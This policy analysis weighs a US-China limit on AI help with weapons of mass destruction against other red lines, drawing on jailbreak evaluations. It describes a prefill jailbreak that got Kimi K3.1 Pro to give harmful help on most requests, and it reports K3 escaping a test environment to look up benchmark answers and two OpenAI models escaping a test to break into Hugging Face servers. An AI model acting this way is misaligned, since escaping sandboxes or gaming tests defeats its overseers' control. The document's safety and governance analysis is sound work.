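Concordia also tested models with 31 jailbreaks, which word or disguise a request so that a model answers what it would normally refuse. Only OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting them. Concordia has no obvious reason to favor American companies, which makes this result more convincing. The risk scores of DeepSeek and of Alibaba's Qwen models rose and then fell in both biology and chemistry, while Tencent's Hunyuan became much riskier in biology. Open-weight models were roughly as safe as closed ones overall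 but did notably worse on biology. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse were improving by early 2026.

The US government reached a similar ranking with a different test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) compared GLM-5.2 with two other Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, and four American models on a private set of sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer questions than the other Chinese models but far more than the American models, and in more detail. CAISI scored whether and how fully a model answered, but not whether the answer was correct, so a model that confidently gave wrong instructions would look dangerous.

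CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which has an interest in the result. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that when CAISI published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The design of the 2026 test also favoured the American models. CAISI ran them with all their filters on, as customers get them, but downloaded the Chinese models and added no filters. This fairly measures what someone with a downloaded copy can do, but it is weak evidence about the apps that Chinese companies run themselves.

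All four American models tested came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that Concordia ranked highest. According to The Next Web, the non-profit FAR.AI discovered universal jailbreaks by the hundred when it tested Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from xAI, so including models from those companies might have narrowed the gap between countries.

SaferAI, another non-profit, judged GLM-5.2 more harshly than CAISI did. The Next Web reports that the model refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks. The two results are compatible because dual-use work has legitimate purposes, and a model that helps with all of it may simply be useful to biologists.

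Even the strongest safeguards sometimes fail. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in testing AI systems by attacking them, reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will succeed. The rate for Google's Gemini 4 Neon is 6.2 per cent for biological weapons and 5.7 per cent for chemical ones. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is 1.4 per cent for chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten tries would be 47 per cent at a rate of 6.2 per cent (1 − 0.938¹⁰) and 13 per cent at a rate of 1.4 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failure and companies can close an account that keeps trying, but a low rate per attempt can still be too high for a weapon that could kill thousands.

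Two prominent state-backed testers have recently concentrated on dangers other than weapons of mass destruction. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework includes tests of hazardous biological and chemical knowledge and of a model's ability to correct laboratory procedures. But *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which updated the laboratory's results with thirteen American and Chinese models, covered cyberattacks, manipulation, deception, self-improvement and self-replication, and left out biology and chemistry. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tested advanced models since 2023, worked with CAISI on the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers only cyber capabilities. This focus is understandable, because models were already breaking into real systems. But it means that governments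 have published less about the biological capabilities of Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model, than about its hacking.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: hacking data out, biology unclear

Moonshot, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. During training, the company had noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it this. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the ability to security material in two later stages of training and removed the material from both.

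Moonshot then tested how much the removal had reduced the model's hacking ability. It gave the model recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and counted how often it could take control of the program within three attempts. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 per cent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, K3, had solved 33.3 per cent. The removal therefore cut the new model's gain over K3 by 9.5 of 57.2 percentage points, or about a sixth.

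This was a real but modest sacrifice. Moonshot deliberately let its new model fall behind an open model from its competitor DeepSeek, which by Moonshot's own count scored 85.7 per cent on the same test.

Maier, Constantin and AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), a Reuters report, do not mention a similar removal for biology or chemistry. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with a lot of further training, so the new model probably still has whatever K3 learned about pathogens in its original training.

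Moonshot apparently trained the model to refuse. In November, researchers at FAR.AI asked it for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and it complied with 0.3 per cent of the requests. When they wrote the opening of the model's answer for it, using the same short text every time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4 per cent of requests. The method worked in every area of danger they tested (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). FAR.AI looks for such weaknesses and has an interest in finding dramatic ones, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss.

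A company that runs a model on its own computers can prevent this trick by not letting users write any part of the answer. Moonshot can do that in its own app but can't control downloaded copies. So an open-weight model's refusals matter much less than what it knows, and Moonshot is not known to have removed any knowledge of biology.

Removal might also work better for biology than it did for hacking. Skill at exploiting software comes partly from general programming ability, which no developer wants to give up. Dangerous knowledge about pathogens is probably easier to separate from the rest of science. OpenAI reported that it had filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in 2025, so developers of open-weight models can at least take this precaution.

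### A line that moves

Moonshot justified the release by saying that it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that closed models available for at least three months were still ahead. This reasoning would allow the release of any open model, however dangerous, as long as someone already sold access to a more dangerous one.

Other developers assess a new model's risk by comparing it with existing open models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates a new model's biological risk as limited because the model adds nothing material to "the open-weight baseline". Before releasing an open programming model, Meta tested it in biology and chemistry alongside existing open models from Alibaba and OpenAI. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that the release was unlikely to create additional catastrophic risk.

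Each of these judgements may be right. If a terrorist can already download an equally helpful model, one more makes little difference, and uplift is supposed to measure that difference. But applying both comparisons in turn causes a problem. One developer releases a more capable closed model with filters, an open model soon comes close to matching it, and the next developer compares its own model with the open one. No single release seems to cross the line, but over a year or two the help available to anyone can grow a great deal. To stop this, an international limit would have to fix the level of help in absolute terms.

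### Why a strict line would cost Chinese developers most

Suppose governments agreed that no developer may release a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen unless its safeguards reliably prevent this. OpenAI could comply by improving its filters and keep selling the model. That would not work for a Moonshot model that anyone can download, so the company would have to withhold the weights or find a way to remove knowledge of the subject from the model.

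This would affect Chinese companies most because they lead in open-weight models. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model in the world when it came out, and Moonshot released the stronger K3 a month later. GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model released six months earlier. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months and warned that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". So a limit that American companies met with filters could start to block Chinese open releases within half a year.

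Western companies that release open models, such as Mistral, Meta, Google and OpenAI, would be affected too. Google and OpenAI could give up open releases more easily because they make most of their AI money from closed models. The Chinese government has also made openness a national cause. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told China's main AI conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", although he warned of AI's dangers in the same speech. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) suggests that limits may now be necessary.

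China may have less to give up than it seems, because Chinese companies already keep some models closed. Alibaba never published the weights of Qwen3-Max, and ByteDance never published those of its main Doubao model. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it, again because of hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A two-week delay is a small sacrifice, but it shows that a Chinese developer can treat releasing a model's weights as a separate decision from launching the model.

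Supporters of open models reply that these models help people protect themselves, and the company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a security breach. This is a decent argument in computer security, where a defender who finds a flaw can fix it. It is weaker in biology, since a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software update. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small filter that anyone can run alongside an open model. It is useful for a business that wants to keep its own service safe, but an attacker will not run it.

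### The misuse that Anthropic and Google found

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Gounder (2026) stresses in *Anthropic report* that the company acted voluntarily. Google reported one case, in which a user tried to create a guide to developing a biological weapon.

Neither disclosure proves anybody was close to having a weapon. Anthropic had to infer what its users intended from technical signs, such as whether the work involved pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It also considered the users' circumstances, such as their country, their institution and whether they hid their identity. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* points out that using a biological tool is almost no evidence of the user's intent. In one of Anthropic's cases, the work was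 explicitly about weakening a pathogen, which is a normal step towards a vaccine, and the company's filters let Claude answer.

Anthropic's users were scientists, who already had some of the skills that a novice lacks, so the cases don't fit the usual picture of a chatbot coaching an untrained loner step by step. A rule that measured only help to novices would miss the help a model gives scientists. Scientists are also much harder to refuse without obstructing medicine.

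Neither company could have found these users if they had run downloaded copies of a model, so the fact that the few known cases involve closed models is no evidence that people misuse open models less.

### What makes companies act?

The frameworks that companies published around the time of the Paris summit are the clearest case of an international commitment changing what companies did. But that commitment was between companies and the British and South Korean hosts, not between rival powers, and it more clearly led companies to produce documents than to add safeguards. No developer appears to have delayed a model or added a filter because of the Bletchley Declaration, what ministers said about weapons in Seoul, or any announcement by American and Chinese leaders.

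Law explains somewhat more, at least for the American companies that signed the European code. But GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies have so much discretion over methods and baselines that officials struggle to compare results. Anthropic's stricter safeguards also came before the European duties began in August 2025, so the law is more likely to keep such practices going than to have started them. DeepSeek may have had Europe in mind when it commissioned Concordia's assessment, since "systemic risk" is a term from the European law, but it may just as well have wanted to repair its reputation.

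Moonshot had several reasons to be careful about hacking. The company had been embarrassed in August when K3 escaped a test environment to look up benchmark answers, and the White House had accused it of using banned American chips. A week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software. The proposal probably came too late to affect the training, though Moonshot may have known something like it was coming. These pressures all came from governments or the public over cyber risk, and the company seems to have faced no comparable pressure over biology.

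Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity probably influences Anthropic and OpenAI more than any treaty does. Lawsuits or scandal could ruin a company whose model helped to cause an epidemic, and both companies sell to businesses and governments that want a reliable supplier. Their staff's convictions also matter, since many joined because they worry about such risks. These motives can produce stronger safeguards than any government has yet demanded, but they vary between companies, and a rival government cannot hold a company to them.

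## Is it the easiest red line to agree on, and what does it leave out?

Rival powers' interests probably overlap most on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, but their leaders put a different limit on AI in writing first. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That limit is clearer than one on AI help with weapons of mass destruction, and both governments gave up almost nothing by accepting it. Limits on AI-enabled cyberattacks, on AI that escapes human control and on autonomous weapons would be harder to agree on than a limit on weapons help, mostly because they would restrict what the powers or their leading companies do themselves.

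The ratings of interest, clarity and cost in this table are rough judgements.

| Limit | Shared interest | Clarity | Cost to the powers | Highest official agreement between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weapons assistance to terrorists** | Very strong | Poor, since nobody has defined how much help is too much | Low for refusals, high for limits on open-weight models | Concern about biotechnology at Bletchley, 2023; Resolution 1540, which does not mention AI |
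| **Human control over nuclear use** | Strong | Good for the final decision, poor for warnings and advice | Almost none | Affirmation by the American and Chinese presidents, 2024 |
| **AI-enabled cyberattack** | Strong against criminals, weak between governments | Poor | High for armed forces and intelligence agencies | Concern about cybersecurity at Bletchley, 2023 |
| **Loss of human control over AI** | Strong in principle | Poor | Possibly very high for leading developers | Concern about control at Bletchley, 2023 |
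| **Autonomous weapons** | Weak | Poor | High for armed forces | Commitment at UN talks to develop rules by 2028 |

### Why did nuclear command come first?

Biden and Xi gave up nothing they wanted when they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, because no president wants a machine to start a nuclear war without permission. They also had no threshold to argue about, since either a person makes that decision or a machine does. A limit on weapons assistance would need a threshold, because a model can give a would-be terrorist anything from a chemistry lesson to step-by-step coaching. It would also depend on private companies, whereas the presidents could keep their promise themselves.

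The promise also left both countries free to use AI to inform the decision. The United States, China and Russia all emphasise AI's value in supporting nuclear commanders, according to a comparison by the researcher Alice Saltini included in an article from the Indian think tank ORF. For example, AI could improve early warning of an attack and reduce false alarms.

A year later, the UN General Assembly tried to extend the principle to nuclear command, control and communications systems. Its resolution of 1 December 2025 demanded human control and oversight of these systems, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. None of the nine nuclear-armed states supported it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted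 no, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. The change of US president may explain part of this, but China also withheld its support, and its leader had not changed.

*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, published by RSIS in Singapore, sets out the governments' reasons. The United States, Britain and France objected that the resolution ignored AI's potential benefits for these systems, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. The resolution isn't binding, but it urged the nuclear powers to publish policies affirming human control and put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

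Besides carrying a president's order, nuclear command systems watch for attacks, help plan responses and manage forces. The RSIS researchers warn that there is little data to train or test AI for this work, that an enemy could tamper with the data, and that operators under pressure may rely too heavily on the system's recommendations. Even a president with full control of the decision could base it on a false alarm.

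Biden and Xi had therefore agreed on the easiest part of the problem. The powers could easily do the same with AI help for weapons, accepting a rule about terrorists but refusing one that covers their own laboratories.

### Cyberattacks

Every government wants to keep criminals out of its hospitals and power stations, and the scientists at the London dialogue treated cyberattacks as a nearer danger than biological misuse. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay under the name Qing Yuan on the practical challenges of global AI governance. The author wrote that criminals had used AI that year for automated attacks on water and electricity systems in many cities, and that the attacks had been traced to several countries.

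But governments also routinely break into one another's networks to spy and to prepare for war. A general ban on AI-enabled attacks would take away a tool the major powers use, while none of them admits to having any use for biological weapons. A ban only on attacks by criminals would raise the question of which hackers secretly work for a state. The line is also hard to draw because finding a flaw in a program is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it.

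Two security experts have suggested a narrower limit. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report, describes proposals that Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published two weeks before Trump and Xi met in Washington. Both took part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. Jiang wants red lines that stop AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and protection for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare.

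Sisson's proposal would require a person to approve the most dangerous cyberattacks. Both governments could keep hacking, so they would give up much less than under a ban. They also share a strong interest in the rule, because the target of an attack might have minutes to work out whether a machine had malfunctioned or a rival had started a war. The proposal is probably the most serious alternative to a limit on help with weapons of mass destruction, since it builds on a principle that both presidents have already accepted.

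It would still be hard to put into practice. Jiang wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together, because otherwise each could use the phrase for a different degree of machine autonomy. Even with a shared definition, the victim of a cyberattack could hardly tell whether a person had approved the attack. Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, but Chinese officials refused to answer American calls on the existing military hotline after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

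### AI that escapes human control

No government gains if an AI system escapes its operators' control, so rivals should be able to agree on this danger at least as easily as on bioterrorism. Before the Beijing summit in May, Michael Jinghan Zeng of City University of Hong Kong told The Standard that there was shared concern about where the AI arms race might lead, including an "out of control" scenario.

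The most striking evidence from China is the Qiushi essay, in which Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that in an intelligence explosion, when AI capabilities grow extremely fast, such models might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for a slowdown. Chinese policymakers had also been preparing for some of the risks that worry researchers at Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

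Qing Yuan's essay does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which counts against the view that they are the obvious place to start. But it doesn't suggest that loss of control would be an easier subject either. Qing Yuan wants safety red lines that nobody may cross, but recommends that countries first build trust on less sensitive topics, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief.

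Two governments can both fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who is to blame and whose companies have to change. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A commentary by Zhong Yan on Qiushi's website treated loss of control as a real risk and presented the incident as proof that the United States pays too little attention to safety.

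A strict limit might also cost those companies a lot. The Beijing red lines would forbid an AI system to improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. Zhipu, whose head signed them, now wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". The limit is so vague that Zhipu could claim to have respected it because its staff approved the whole process. It is also hard to test. A specialist can check in an afternoon whether a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, but nobody has a reliable test of whether a highly capable model would stay under control. Kelly and colleagues may be right that loss of control is the most important common cause for the United States and China, but a first agreement on it would be much harder to reach.

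### Autonomous weapons

The powers' interests diverge most over weapons that select and attack targets without a person's approval. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, for a resolution that encouraged more discussion of these weapons and called on states to work towards finishing the elements of a possible agreement. The resolution did not ban anything, but the United States and Russia voted no and China abstained. No member of the European Union voted no and only Poland abstained, so most of Europe voted differently from both Washington and Beijing.

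The United States also voted against a resolution, passed by 167 votes to 5, to hold informal talks on military AI in general. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's objection that it might lead to a "global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. The talks took place in Geneva in June 2026 anyway, and Klare (2026) writes in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that they were the first on the subject under UN auspices.

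Separate talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a commitment to develop rules by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Because it includes a date, this goes further on paper than anything rivals have agreed about AI help with weapons of mass destruction. But CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and other large arms producers had weakened the text, and that it left open whether the rules would be legally binding.

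Armed forces have strong reasons to resist giving up autonomous weapons. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. A country that gave up autonomous weapons might lose a war to one that kept them, but no country loses military strength by keeping pathogens from terrorists. If China confirmed Bessent's account of what the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen about military decisions, that would be a major change.

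A red line against helping with weapons of mass destruction is easier to agree on than these limits only because most versions of it concern terrorists. A version that also covered governments would restrict their armed forces too, and it would probably meet as much resistance as a ban on autonomous weapons.

### What a line around terrorists leaves out

The most important omission is states' own weapons programmes. The United States and China each suspect the other of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. In its annual compliance reports, the State Department has said for years that some Chinese research with both civilian and military uses raises concerns under the convention. It also says it cannot tell whether China eliminated the biological weapons programme that Washington believes the country once had. China denies ever having had one. It has demanded that the United States open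 Fort Detrick, an army research centre in Maryland, to outsiders and explain its work with laboratories in Ukraine. In April 2025 the White House blamed a Chinese laboratory for COVID-19, and a Chinese government white paper suggested that the virus might have appeared in the United States first.

These accusations would come up almost immediately if negotiators tried to include government laboratories, so leaving the laboratories out makes an agreement much easier to reach. But it exempts the actors with the most money, skill and equipment, as the Soviet programme showed. Governments will probably want models without the usual refusals for their own defensive research, and a rival has no good way to tell whether such a model is helping to design a vaccine or a weapon.

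A limit that mentions only non-state actors also leaves out help to allied governments. Existing treaties partly fill this gap. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five recognised nuclear powers to help any other state build a nuclear weapon, and the Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to help anyone make a biological one. Neither treaty has an exception for help from an AI model. But both superpowers have been lenient with proliferators they needed, so each would have reason to expect the other to do it again. Leaving allies out of a pledge on AI would avoid an argument about North Korea or some future American partner, but a friendly government could still get the help.

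Specialised biological models are a more technical gap. Researchers train them on DNA, proteins or other biological data, and use them to predict or design molecules. Users often enter a sequence instead of a question, so a rule that models must refuse dangerous requests doesn't suit these models well. Many come from universities and need far less computing power than a large chatbot, which puts them below the computing thresholds in European and Californian law. An article from Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute in Honolulu, warns that an individual or small group could combine freely available model designs with biological data without anyone noticing. It recommends that the United States and China develop common norms for open models of this kind.

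For now, specialised biology models mostly help people who already know some biology, so an agreement covering only general chatbots would still address the risk from novices that worries Amodei and others. But a chatbot can explain how to use a specialised model. Covering specialised models too would make the agreement more useful but harder to reach, because thousands of academic biologists would have to follow it and many would object.

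### Could the AI race revive fear of biological weapons?

Nathan Paxton, who works on biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, thinks the competition over AI could itself make biological weapons more likely. His argument is about what governments believe about each other, and it would hold even if AI gave neither side a better weapon.

Paxton's premise is that governments want biological weapons for a larger purpose, such as security, prestige or regime survival. If that purpose changes, their interest in the weapons can change too. Outsiders cannot easily detect such a change, so they have to guess at a rival's intentions. The political scientist Robert Jervis showed that leaders tend to assume the worst and let suspicion in one area spread to others.

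Politicians and company leaders in the United States now say that their country must keep its lead in AI and shut China out of the gains. Some also say that AI could soon have unprecedented power and has perhaps a 10 to 25 per cent chance of ending humanity. Chinese leaders who hear both statements may conclude that Washington is trying to monopolise something extremely dangerous. They might then start to see American biological research, which they used to consider defensive, as preparation for a weapon. China could respond with more secret research of its own, which would alarm Washington. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one country's attempt to protect itself looks threatening to another.

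The Soviet programme gives this some support, since a false belief about American anthrax seems to have enlarged it. But Paxton describes a possibility, and there is no public sign that AI has changed China's view of American intentions. He also notes that biological weapons are slower and less predictable than other weapons. A government that felt threatened by American AI would probably spend first on chips, missiles or cyber forces.

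Even if Paxton is right, China would not want terrorists to have a pathogen. The two governments would still share an interest in stopping them, but would find it harder to act on it. A country that suspects its rival of building biological weapons won't want to share its tests or explain what its own models can do. It may also doubt that the rival is sincere about its safeguards, and so see less reason to pay for its own. So an agreement that doesn't cover states' own weapons programs may still fail because of what each power believes the other is doing in its laboratories.

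### How much help, who checks, and what stays legal?

Governments could sign a statement about terrorists without deciding how much help from an AI model is too much. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI bio, RAND Advance AIxBio Safety During Paris AI Action Summit* describes a meeting of biosecurity specialists on AI during the February 2025 summit. They stressed that technical experts needed to agree on which AI capabilities pose an unacceptable biological risk, and that politicians then had to support the definitions. Ministers in Seoul had promised nine months earlier to work on thresholds. Leaving the limit open makes an agreement easier to sign but harder to use later, because each power could accuse the other's developers of crossing a line the two had never defined.

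They would also have to decide who checks compliance. Each side can test the other's public models, but someone would have to settle disputes about the results. Trump's idea of using AI to verify the Biological Weapons Convention might have helped. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025), the chance to export American technology could keep Washington interested, but talks on the convention move slowly and the administration might turn to other forums. China would probably not accept an American system, since that would mean using American software to check Chinese laboratories. A first agreement is therefore likely to rely on each country's own tests, which avoids this dispute but leaves private models unchecked.

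Protection for peaceful research could be the most difficult detail. At the end of October 2026, the General Assembly's disarmament committee passed a Chinese resolution on the peaceful use of technology, the fourth China had submitted since 2021. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the resolution defends developing countries' right to use technology for peaceful purposes and urges states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations. China would probably want similar language in any pledge on AI and biology. American officials might suspect that Beijing meant to use that language to challenge export controls on chips.

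Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have already promised each other the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and they have argued about that promise for decades. Negotiators could repeat the old wording and leave the dispute unresolved. If they tried to settle it, even a short pledge about terrorists could take a long time to negotiate, because they would have to negotiate about trade as well.

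### A first step or a substitute?

Supporters of a narrow agreement argue that it is possible now and would get officials used to working together. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted the first talks to create a common understanding of AI, not to negotiate specific outcomes. Critics reply that a narrow agreement would take the place of harder limits and let the great powers restrict everyone else while exempting themselves.

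The best evidence for the habit-building argument is the regular meetings on proliferation that American and Soviet officials held during the Cold War. But a joint statement doesn't guarantee meetings. After Biden and Xi made their nuclear statement in 2024, almost two years passed before their governments held another formal discussion of AI's risks. A pledge on weapons assistance would probably do more good with regular work attached, such as comparing how each country tests models for biological risks.

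Critics are right that the powers exempt themselves. All nine nuclear-armed states refused to support the resolution on nuclear command. They also boycotted the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which ended in early December 2026. At the conference, the 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called for human control of those weapons and warned of the risks of AI, according to *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026). Melissa Parke, who leads a campaign against nuclear weapons, said that the conference had still influenced the nuclear powers. Her examples, a British inquiry into nuclear test veterans and a French law on compensation for test victims, matter to the people concerned but don't restrict any weapons.

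It is harder to show that a narrow agreement takes the place of a broader one. The strongest example is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Radioactive fallout fell sharply, and so did public pressure for a complete ban. The two superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Countries did not finish negotiating a complete ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force. However, the superpowers had failed to agree on inspections for underground tests, so the alternative in 1963 was probably no treaty.

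Likewise, a pledge about terrorists today would probably not displace a ban on autonomous weapons or a strict rule on self-improving AI, because the powers are nowhere near accepting either. That risk would grow if public fear began pushing governments towards broader limits, because leaders could point to their pledge on bioweapons as proof that they had already acted. The test ban of 1963 similarly calmed people who had worried mainly about fallout.

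Diplomats faced this choice when they negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1968 Britain proposed banning biological weapons first, because that looked easier, and leaving chemical weapons for later. The Soviet Union and many other countries objected that this would delay a ban on chemical weapons, though the Soviet Union accepted the split in 1971. As a compromise, the convention committed its members to keep negotiating in good faith on chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, almost 21 years after the biological one, and included the inspections the earlier treaty lacked. A pledge on AI and terrorists could include a similar promise to keep negotiating about government laboratories or loss of control, preferably with a deadline.
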